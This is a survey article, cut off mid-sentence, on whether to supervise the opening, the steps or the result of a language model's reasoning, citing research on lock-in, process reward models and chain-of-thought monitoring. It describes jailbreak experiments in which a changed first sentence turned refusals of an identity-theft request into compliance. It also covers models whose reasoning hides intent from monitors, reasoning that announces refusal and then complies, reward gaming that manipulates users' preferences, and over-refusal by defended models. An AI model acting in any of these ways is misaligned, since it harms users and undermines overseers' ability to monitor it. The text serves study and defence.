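# Supervising the Start of an AI Model's Reasoning or the Whole of It

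## What it means to supervise a start, a path or a result

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write their output one word after another. On a hard task, a model may produce thousands of words of reasoning before it gives an answer, and the people responsible for it have to choose which of those words to check, correct or reward. Some researchers concentrate on the beginning, where the model settles on a plan, an interpretation of the request or a refusal. Others want feedback on every step, and still others would judge only the result. The choice affects how developers train models and how companies monitor them in use. Regulators make a similar choice when they weigh approving an AI product before release against continuing to supervise it afterwards.

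### How a language model writes

The model writes in tokens, which are short words or word fragments. Byte-pair encoding, the common method for building a vocabulary of tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the resulting vocabulary for English text as on the order of ten thousand tokens. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the request and everything it has written so far. A sampling procedure then draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text. The model cannot erase a token, so it can only correct or contradict earlier tokens by writing more.

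The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the request and $o$ is the output, which is $l$ tokens long. The token at position $t$ is $o_t$, and $o_{<t}$ is all the output tokens before it. The vertical bar means "given", and $\prod$ means multiplying the factors for every position from 1 to $l$. The letter $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, if the first token has probability 0.6, and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the pair has probability 0.3.

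Cutting the output after its first $k$ tokens splits the product in two:

$$p_\theta(o \mid q) = p_\theta(o_{\le k} \mid q)\; p_\theta(o_{>k} \mid q, o_{\le k})$$

The left-hand factor is the probability of the opening, and the right-hand factor is the probability of everything after it, given that opening. Each later choice is therefore conditioned on the earlier ones, but the equation does not determine how strong their influence is. A later token may depend heavily on the opening or hardly at all, and only experiments on a particular model can show which. Baptista and colleagues also point out that a single set of parameters serves every position, because separate parameters for each would require too much data and storage. Training that rewards only good openings thus also changes the parameters that produce the later steps, and may improve or worsen those steps.

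A model's trajectory is everything it produces on one task, from the first token or action to the last. The opening may be a few tokens, a sentence or a stated plan. The model's starting commitment is the goal, plan, answer or refusal that the opening expresses.

### How training shapes the output

Developers first pretrain a model on a vast amount of existing text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives that text a high probability. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions or polite refusals, which the model learns to imitate.

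Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output. The model writes several attempts, a scoring rule gives each a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. To keep the model close to its earlier version, developers commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. When no simple rule can score an attempt, they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good it is. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used reward models in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. In reranking, the model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and they used the scores only to choose among them.

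A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that precedes the final answer. The chain of thought consists of tokens like any others. If $r$ is the chain of thought and $a$ the answer, the model first samples $r$ given the request, and then samples $a$ given both the request and $r$:

$$p_\theta(r, a \mid q) = p_\theta(r \mid q)\; p_\theta(a \mid q, r)$$

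DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way to produce such a model. The company took a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct final answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and for putting its reasoning between set markers. It placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's average score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

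### Which part, and when

A supervisor has to decide which part of the trajectory to supervise and, separately, whether to do so during training or while the model runs. Entry-point supervision trains, checks or constrains only the start of the trajectory. Process supervision gives feedback on the intermediate steps, either one at a time or as a whole trace. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. All three can be used at either time.

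| Part supervised | In training | While the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Fine-tuning on preferred first sentences | Reading or replacing the plan before the model goes on |
| Steps | Rewarding or penalising each line of a solution | Monitoring the reasoning and actions as they appear |
| Result | Rewarding a correct final answer | Checking the answer before the user receives it |

Supervision in training changes the model's parameters, so it also affects requests that no supervisor will ever see, though it may not have the intended effect on them. Supervision at run time leaves the parameters unchanged and acts only on the trajectory being supervised. Its success depends on monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines as the degree to which observers can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it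 is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Real systems mix these options. When training the final version of its model, DeepSeek-AI based rewards for mathematics on the final answer, for helpfulness on the final summary that the user reads, and for harmlessness on the entire response, including the reasoning. The research organisation Ought treats process and outcome as two ends of a spectrum. Its example of trust in a process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the plan and the modules, although they had no earlier launches of the same telescope to judge by.

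A well-known experiment in process supervision also spans both times. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used human judgements on 800,000 steps of mathematical solutions to train a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. They then used its scores to pick the best of many finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never received the feedback, so the experiment tests how well step-level judgements select good reasoning, but not how well they teach it.

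### A problem and a request under three kinds of supervision

One problem in that experiment is to find the numerator of a fraction that is equivalent to 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. In a sound solution, the numerator is $x$ and the denominator is $3x-7$, so $x/(3x-7)=2/5$. Multiplying out gives $5x=2(3x-7)$, which expands to $5x=6x-14$, so $x=14$.

Suppose that a model makes a mistake in the expansion and writes $5x=6x-7$, which gives 7. A supervisor who reads only the opening sees the right unknown and denominator, and approves. A supervisor of results compares 7 with the known answer and rejects the solution, without learning where it failed. Only a supervisor of steps can point to the faulty line. Lightman and colleagues had people label each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first incorrect one, so even their labels don't show what a model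 does after a mistake.

Suppose instead that the model misreads "less" as "more" and writes the denominator as $3x+7$. This gives $5x=6x+14$, so $x=-14$. If the model then drops the minus sign, it gets 14, the correct answer. A check of the result would accept this solution despite its two wrong steps, while a check of the opening would have stopped it at the second line.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave a small reasoning model a request it ought to refuse, which was to educate someone on how to commit identity theft and use stolen credit cards. They fixed the first sentence of the chain of thought, let the model write the rest 15 times, and scored each final response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific compliance). The average score was 0.98 when the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft",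 but every run scored 0.00 when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft".

For this model and this request, a supervisor of the opening can determine nearly everything that follows. But the two sentences differ in little more than who is asking, and a human reader would probably let both pass. The supervisor has to know what tends to follow each sentence, which takes repeated sampling like that done by Yamaguchi and colleagues. Other openings determine less of what follows. A first sentence about how "to educate someone" on the crime gave an average of 0.18 with a wide spread, and the same sentence gave 0.58 in a second model trained on outputs from the same larger model.

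A supervisor that checks each step can see when the reasoning moves from describing the request to planning an answer, and can intervene there. It would also notice reasoning that explains a method of theft in detail before ending in a polite refusal, which a supervisor that checks only the result would count as a success. Whether this matters depends on who can read the reasoning. If the user sees only a harmless final answer, most of the harm is gone. But when the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps, an action taken partway through has already had its effect by the time anyone checks the result.

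### Where the positions part

Disagreement about what to supervise comes down largely to four matters of fact, and the answers may differ between models and tasks.

One question is where in the trajectory the model decides whether to refuse or comply. A chat model without a chain of thought has to decide in the first words of its answer, and safety training in such models mainly changes those first few tokens, which is known as shallow safety alignment. In a reasoning model, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note, the decision could come before the chain of thought, anywhere within it, or at the transition from reasoning to answer. Research on faster generation offers a hint. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) describes a method in which the model drafts an answer from its unfinished reasoning while the chain of thought continues in parallel, then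 keeps whatever part of the draft the completed reasoning supports. The method saves up to 24.1% of generation time on coding and other long structured tasks, where the model commits to the broad structure early. But they found that a draft is useful only after a substantial fraction of the reasoning, so the details of an answer seem to settle later than its outline.

Supervising an early decision is enough only if that decision persists. Later steps may move away from the starting commitment (drift) or return to a sound course after a bad step (recovery). DeepSeek-AI prints a solution in which the model squares both sides of an equation, continues for some lines, writes "wait" and starts again from the original equation. The use of that word in the model's reflections increased suddenly during training. Judging this solution by its opening would mean judging an approach that the model later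 reconsidered. Step-level feedback can also misjudge such a case. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so a later recovery earned no credit.

Outcome supervision rests on the assumption that a faulty path will lead to a wrong result. To test this, Uesato and colleagues measured two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. On grade-school word problems, the best earlier system had a trace error rate of 14.0%, and their best system reduced it to 3.4%. Both figures come from 2022 models doing easy arithmetic, and the rates for current models may be quite different. Whatever the rates, a developer can automatically discard solutions with wrong answers but has no such filter for wrong steps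 behind right answers. Those steps matter more to a student who copies the method than to a clerk who needs only the number.

Supervising the steps, or an opening that is a written plan, makes sense only if the written reasoning is good evidence of what produces the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend this monitoring but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. More recent findings support the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining improves a model's ability to solve problems without writing its reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can increase its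 control over what the chain of thought contains. The company expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests of models that several of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening.

Rewarding particular reasoning steps in training may teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which would make that reasoning less useful to a run-time monitor. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges this conflict and leaves open whether process supervision might still be worthwhile. People outside the developer may also be unable to see the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI vendors offer, OpenAI returns summaries of its models'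 reasoning instead of the raw text, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. A customer or regulator with only this access can supervise results but has to take much of the path on trust.

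## The case for supervising the start

People who favour supervising the start of a model's reasoning argue that the opening fixes the plan and the later steps mostly elaborate it. If they are right, a supervisor who secures a good opening has little left to do, and correcting a few dozen tokens takes far less work than reading thousands. A small correction should also leave the model's other abilities nearly intact. The same reasoning motivates refusal prefixes and training constraints on the first five tokens of an answer.

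A little probability makes the argument more exact. Let $V(o_{\le k})$ be the probability that a trajectory with the opening $o_{\le k}$ ends well, whether that means a correct answer or a safe one. The model's overall chance of ending well is the average of $V$ over the openings it might write:

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid q) = \sum_{o_{\le k}} p_\theta(o_{\le k} \mid q)\; V(o_{\le k})$$

Entry-point supervision is meant to make openings with a high $V$ more likely. Its possible benefit depends on how much $V$ varies between openings. Suppose a model writes two openings equally often. If one leads to success 90% of the time and the other 30%, the model succeeds 60% of the time, and always using the better opening would raise this to 90%. If the rates were 62% and 58%, always using the better opening would add only two percentage points.

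### How much an opening constrains the rest

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, estimated $V$ by experiment. They collected correct and incorrect outputs for each problem in a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions, kept the first 15% of each output, and had the same model continue it eight times. Openings from incorrect outputs lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and openings from correct outputs raised it by up to 20.2. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening to prompt the model to reconsider recovered at most 9.2 points. They call this the Beginning Lock-in Effect, and found that it appears within the first 15% of the tokens and is largely complete by 35%. *Re²* (2026) similarly reports that, for most incorrect responses, continuing from the first 20% markedly reduced accuracy.

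Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train only the opening. Their method updates the model on the first 15% of each output's tokens, and extends this in stages to 35% as progress stalls. It rewards each opening according to how many of eight further completions reach the correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family rose from an average of 59.7% to 74.3% on five benchmarks. DAPO, a standard method that trains on every token, raised the same model to 68.9%. An older Qwen model also gained up to 9 points when it continued from openings that a newly trained model had written.

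The reward in this method still comes from final answers, so the method combines outcome supervision with training on the opening. A developer can therefore improve openings without knowing what makes one good, but has to generate several completions for each one. Average accuracy was 69.4% with eight extra completions per opening and 60.5% with one.

Much shorter openings can matter too. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a base model came close to the performance of the fully trained one by continuing from the first 20 tokens, about a sentence, of output from a version that carried the main component of a reinforcement learning update. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), changing a first word such as "Okay" can switch a model between long reasoning with backtracking and a short, direct solution. The models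 it examines choose between these styles based more on irrelevant wording than on the problem's structure. A supervisor therefore has reason to step in, because the model is making an important choice badly.

### Training on a few opening tokens

*The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) went further and trained on the openings of solutions without checking any answers. Its method, Unsupervised Prefix Fine-Tuning, relies on the fact that a model's attempts at a problem tend to begin alike. All 16 solutions sampled for a puzzle about packing textbooks into boxes started with "To determine the probability that all three mathematics textbooks" and diverged only later.

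The method needs a list of questions but no answers. For about 90% of the questions, the model writes only the first few tokens of a single solution. Ji and colleagues used 8 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, and 32 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematical one. They used 128 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, because its responses are over four times as long as the mathematical model's. For the remaining 10% of questions, the model writes one complete solution, right or wrong, so that training on fragments does not make it forget how to finish. The developer then fine-tunes the model on all this text, with an added instruction in the short examples that asks only for the initial step. Training maximises the sum

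$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_p,\; r_{<t} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(r_{<t} \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f,\; r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a question, $r$ a complete solution and $r_{<t}$ its opening. $D_p$ contains the questions for which the model writes only an opening, and $D_f$ those for which it writes everything. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the sampled questions and text. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

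Ji and colleagues did not need to filter solutions for correctness because the first tokens reveal almost nothing about it. They took correct and incorrect solutions to 500 questions, cut them off at successive tokens and had the model complete each fragment 32 times. After four tokens, the mathematical model reached the right answer from 85.7% of the fragments of correct solutions and 86.1% of those of incorrect ones, so a filter would not have selected better openings. The success rates diverged later in the solutions. Llama's rate from correct solutions rose from 54.2% at the start to 96.2% by token 512, while its rate from incorrect solutions fell.

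For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on full correct solutions. This standard method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, samples 16 solutions per question, discards those with wrong answers and trains on one of the rest. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks after training on the same 12,000 questions.

| Model | Before training | Full correct solutions | Mostly openings, unchecked |
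|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.2% | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.2% | 57.2% | 58.7% |

Rejection sampling used 36.9 million sampled tokens for Llama and 51.7 million for the mathematical model, while the prefix method used 0.2 million and 0.6 million. Ji and colleagues put the saving in training time at 75%.

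The accuracy gains are small enough to need caution. One of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer moves the average by 0.8 points. Ji and colleagues also chose the prefix lengths for the first two models based on accuracy on another of the four benchmarks. The efficiency comparison is more secure, as is a second result from training on 100,000 hard questions with no filtering. Training mostly on openings raised the reasoning model's average from 57.2% to 61.6%, whereas training on full unchecked solutions lowered it to 56.4%, probably because the full solutions taught the model its own late mistakes.

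These results show that training on openings takes little compute and is safe, but they don't show that openings decide the outcome. If right and wrong solutions start equally well, $V$ hardly varies over the first few tokens. The lock-in that Sun and colleagues found concerns a much longer stretch, the first 15% of the chain of thought, which is 1,500 tokens in a 10,000-token chain. By then the model has done a good deal of work, and supervising the start means reading several pages.

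### Asking for an answer after the first step

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined openings of this longer kind, ending the first step at the word "Alternatively", which reasoning models often use when they change approach. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters each wrote 64 chains of thought for 60 AIME problems, and the researchers excluded the problems that a model always or never solved. They then cut each chain of thought after its first step, inserted the marker that closes the reasoning, and had the model answer at once, so that they could compare this early answer with the final answer from the full chain of thought.

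When the early answer was wrong, the final answer was much more likely to be wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 40% lower on average than when the early answer was right. The drop was 43% on the hardest problems and 33% on the easiest, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. The correlation between the correctness of the two answers was 0.60, where 1 would mean that they always agreed. The link is strong, but a wrong early answer doesn't prove a bad start, because the first step may be sound but unfinished, so that the model has to guess.

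In a further experiment, Liao and colleagues changed the start deliberately. They took the summary that a model writes after solving a problem correctly, deleted the sentences that announce the answer, and presented the rest as the model's first step. In a second version, they also changed the result that remained in the working by 1 or 10. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94.8% with the correct version to 28.5% with the altered one, and the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. The wrong start clearly caused these failures. But this first step is almost a complete solution, so the experiment mostly measures how readily a model accepts a worked result and provides less evidence about the influence of an early plan.

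Supervising the start makes it possible to discard bad attempts early. Sampling 64 full solutions and taking the most common answer is accurate but uses many tokens. Liao and colleagues had four models write only the first 512 tokens of each solution, scored these openings with a process reward model, and continued the best 16. This used less than 30% of the tokens, and average accuracy stayed within about a point of full sampling, sometimes above it. Openings of 256 tokens worked less well, probably because they gave the reward model too little reasoning to judge. The method also needs a good reward model, and theirs was specific to mathematics.

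Much of the reasoning after a good first step may be unnecessary. The models wrote about as much further reasoning when their early answer was right as when it was wrong. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a finding that models like OpenAI's o1 reached the correct answer in their first solution over 92% of the time, while later solutions took up roughly 40% of the tokens. It also cites a test of seven kinds of interference with reasoning, in which early interference did more damage than late interference.

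### Correcting the first unsafe steps

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues for intervening early in a model's reasoning to make it safer. The paper covers models that reason about images and text, and tests them with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around safety training. Training for better reasoning had made some of these models much easier to jailbreak. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time against a base model and 69.07% of the time against the reasoning model built on it.

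The SafeThink defence does not change the model's parameters. Each time the model generates a reasoning step, a separate safety model scores the reasoning so far from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). If the score is at least 0, SafeThink keeps the step. Otherwise, it discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

Ghosal and colleagues chose a threshold of 0 because higher scores brought little more safety. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated about 90% of responses above that threshold as safe, and the share did not keep rising at higher scores. Raising the threshold to 0.3 triggered needless corrections and cut one model's accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, from 65.0% to 61.4%.

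To find the phrase, they had GPT-4 read unsafe reasoning and suggest corrections of one to five tokens. They looked for a phrase that made a safe next step likely while changing the model's distribution over next steps as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. The phrase had to mention safety, since "Wait, think again" failed to bring the score above the threshold. Resampling without a phrase also failed, as even the best of 20 candidate steps stayed below the threshold, but with the phrase two candidates could be enough. Under attack, the model could still reason safely but almost never did so on its own.

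In the experiment most relevant to entry-point supervision, Ghosal and colleagues let SafeThink make corrections only in the first $m$ steps, so $m = 0$ left the model undefended. On three model-benchmark pairs, the attack success rate dropped steeply as $m$ rose, reached the safe range by $m = 3$ and often by $m = 2$, and then levelled off. Later steps mostly stayed safe without correction. In the main results, SafeThink reduced LlamaV-o1's attack success rate on the JailbreakV-28K benchmark from 63.33% to 5.74%. The test was strict, counting an attack as successful if any one of three responses contained harmful content in its reasoning or answer.

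They also offer a reason why a brief correction should do little damage elsewhere. Write $\pi$ for the original model's distribution over trajectories and $\pi^{(m)}$ for the distribution with corrections in the first $m$ steps. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(m)} \,\|\, \pi\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t}, s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the request, $z_{<t}$ the reasoning before step $t$, and $s$ the corrective phrase. The total change is at most the sum of the changes at the corrected steps, so fewer corrections mean a smaller limit. The inequality is only a rough guide, because it ignores the effect on later steps of a phrase that remains in the text. Measured accuracy is better evidence. The next table compares the average results of several defences.

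| Defence | Attack success rate | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01% | 63.51% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.09% | 54.41% |
| Fixed opening, "Let's think about safety first" | 31.75% | 60.86% |
| SafeThink | 5.30% | 63.46% |

SafeThink added between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds to a response that took about 7 to 9 seconds.

However, SafeThink is not purely a check on the start, because its monitor reads the trace as it unfolds and corrects a step only after seeing that it is unsafe. The fixed opening sentence is closer to supervising only the start, since it is inserted before the model writes anything, but it still left nearly a third of attacks successful. The evidence therefore favours reading the first few steps and correcting them where necessary over dictating the first words. A supervisor who stops reading after the third step still has to assume that the benchmark pattern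 holds for the request at hand.

The tests also don't show whether SafeThink makes a model refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, since MathVista measures accuracy on mathematical problems. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested several other defences for reasoning models and found that they largely shifted the models towards such over-refusal. SafeThink might avoid this because it acts only below a threshold.

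### Predicting safety from unfinished reasoning

A supervisor who stops early needs to know how the trajectory will end. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how well people and machines can predict this. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models that developers had fine-tuned on mathematics without further safety training. They then cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from there, which showed how safe its response would be if it stopped reasoning at that point.

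They compared readers of the text with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it writes). They scored each by F1, which combines the share of its "safe" predictions that were right with the share of safe responses it found. On the full reasoning from one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69 out of 100 and the text classifiers about 50. In a smaller comparison, seven computer science graduate students and GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe. The text was often misleading. A model might call a request illegal, conclude that it should refuse, and then give the requested instructions.

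The probe's F1 score rose steadily as it saw more of the reasoning, from about 50 before the first sentence to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction required around half of the chain of thought. This supports early supervision, because checking half the reasoning takes less work than checking all of it, and the supervisor can stop a harmful response before the model writes it. But half a chain of thought is much more than its start, and the best predictor needs the model's activations, which outside auditors can rarely access.

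Ri and colleagues found a much earlier signal by training probes on the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. They tested the probes on four open models with harmful and harmless requests. The probes separated eventual refusals from eventual compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. These results are hard to compare with those of Chan and colleagues, because the models and measures differ and Chan and colleagues obtained their steady rise with probes trained on complete reasoning. Correctness may also be predictable early. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that the first few reasoning tokens carry a signal of whether the answer will be right,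 even after controlling for difficulty.

An early signal in the activations doesn't help someone who reads only the opening text. In Ri and colleagues' tests, a classifier given the first token itself did little better than chance. A good prediction also doesn't show that changing the opening would change the result, since the request may determine both. Testing that requires an intervention, such as SafeThink's.

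### Larger models and longer tasks

One objection is that nearly all of these experiments use small open models on tasks that end within a single response. Liao and colleagues point out that companies selling access to closed models generally don't let researchers insert text into the reasoning, which partly explains the reliance on open models.

Their own data suggest that a model's size affects whether it recovers from a flawed first step. They built a benchmark of 53 mathematical problems, each with a flawed first step, and kept only flaws from which models of 7 and 14 billion parameters had failed to recover. Most of the eight models they then tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points when they had to continue from the flawed step. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. Larger models may recover better, but they may also find a small model's mistake easier to spot than their own. *Fragile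 Thoughts* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2 kept nearly full accuracy when steps were removed from their reasoning or added to it. But so did a model with 4 billion parameters, so these changes were probably too mild to test lock-in.

Small models don't always fit the argument. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that on grade-school problems, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had the right answer after the first step in under 5% of the cases they eventually got right. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examines a 4-billion-parameter model's failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems, cutting each attempt at ten points and sampling 16 continuations from each point. In the examples it plots, the model often succeeded when continuing from the early cuts, and its chances collapsed only later. A supervisor who checked only the opening would have been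 right to approve those attempts, even though they went on to fail.

Long tasks pose a different difficulty because an agent keeps receiving new information that might change its course. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this with coding agents that fix real software bugs. Each turn consists of one action by the agent and one response from the computer. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model that initially fixed 44.5% of the test bugs. Standard reinforcement learning on complete runs raised this to 49.7%. A second version used the same final test results but updated the model only on the first 40 turns, and it reached 49.8%. A third version, which stopped each run at turn 40 and had a judge model score it against a list of criteria, reached 51.6% with about half the tokens.

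Yao and colleagues explain this much as Sun and colleagues explain lock-in. Their agents often corrected small errors, such as opening the wrong file, but rarely abandoned a mistaken first guess about a fault's cause. The approach also worked on a larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, without training. Scoring its unfinished runs every 20 turns and continuing only the promising ones fixed 64.8% of the faults. The best method that compared complete runs fixed 63.4%, and choosing at random fixed 58.6%. Scoring every 60 turns raised the figure to 67.6%, so reading further before scoring still helped.

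This is the best answer so far to the objection about short tasks, but forty turns is long for a start. Complete runs in the training experiment averaged about 60 turns, so the shortened ones covered roughly two-thirds of a typical task. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written the criteria for judging them by comparing earlier runs with their test results, so the criteria also came from outcome supervision. Even with these criteria, the judge preferred the better of two shortened runs only 60.9% of the time when their test results would have differed.

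## The case for supervising every step

Yao and colleagues could use test results, but many tasks produce no such results, or produce them only decades later. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought give this as one of two reasons to supervise how a system works. It could take thirty years to learn whether a model's forecast about a vaccine was right, but people can judge today whether each stage of the forecast is sound.

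Their other reason is that a capable system may learn to game whatever measure of results its developers reward. Developers can't fully specify what they want, so they reward a proxy. If corrupting a sensor or an institution raises the proxy more easily than good work does, strong enough training will eventually produce a system that corrupts it. Uesato and colleagues give a milder example, an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction. It gains by steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, an action earns no extra reward for any change it later causes in their preferences. The assistant could still influence them, but training would no longer encourage it to.

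Ought proposes breaking a long task into short subtasks that each make sense alone, and training a system on human demonstrations or feedback for each. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, list candidate studies, and check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people with a low risk of bias. It would then discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. A person who has no idea whether the final advice is right can still check those stages. Most systems will mix the two approaches, and the essay places several designs for the same task along a spectrum:

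| Task | Outcome | In between | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Tune the whole system to users' ratings | Define the evaluation process, but fit a few weights to ratings | Split "is this result trustworthy?" into smaller questions and train a model on each |
| Question answering | Train one network to turn questions into answers | Keep separate stages, but learn search queries that lead to highly rated answers | Train each stage on human examples of searching, extracting and summarising |
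| Business advice | Train on long-term returns | Imitate human decisions, with a predictor of returns to break near-ties | Imitate decisions that a well-informed supervisor approves in advance |

The essay concedes that developers will constantly be tempted to supervise outcomes instead of steps. They can almost always improve a single metric by training the whole system on it, but the system's parts then gradually lose their separate meanings. This happened in computer vision and language processing, and in the training of DeepSeek-R1.

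A chain of thought is also a weaker kind of process than the one Ought describes, because a single network writes all the steps.

### Right answers and right reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language, using grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. Their most process-based method fine-tuned the model on solutions written by people. In their most outcome-based method, the model wrote its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. The only human reasoning this second model received was five worked examples in its prompt.

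For each problem, they then chose one of 96 solutions by taking the most common answer, using a process reward model, or using an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer is right.

| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
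| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome training and imitation gave similarly accurate final answers, although outcome training needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question and imitation needed hundreds. They differed much more in trace error, the share of correctly answered problems with a wrong step in the reasoning. One question asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

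Better reasoning may also make it easier to know when to trust a model. When models could decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell by a factor of about five for models trained on human solutions and about three for the outcome-trained model.

However, outcome labels provided much of the benefit of step labels. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Their lowest trace error, 3.4%, came from reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model, compared with 3.8% for the process reward model. They warn that these results may not extend from mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers,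 to settings where bad behaviour can raise the score.

The trace error rates are also rough estimates, because the annotators who checked 200 correctly answered problems per model often disagreed. The 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one were enough. The differences among the three lowest figures therefore mean little, and even the gap between 19.8% and 11.4% is uncertain.

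### How a process reward model works

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two kinds of reward model by what they take in and predict. For a problem $q$ and a solution $s$ with steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, s), \qquad p_t = \mathrm{PRM}\big([q, s_{1:t-1}],\, s_t\big)$$

The outcome reward model (ORM) gives one probability $p$ that the final answer is correct. The process reward model (PRM) gives a probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct, given the problem and the steps before it.

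To train a process reward model, developers collect solutions from a language model and obtain a label $y_t$ for each step, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. They then adjust a second language model to minimise

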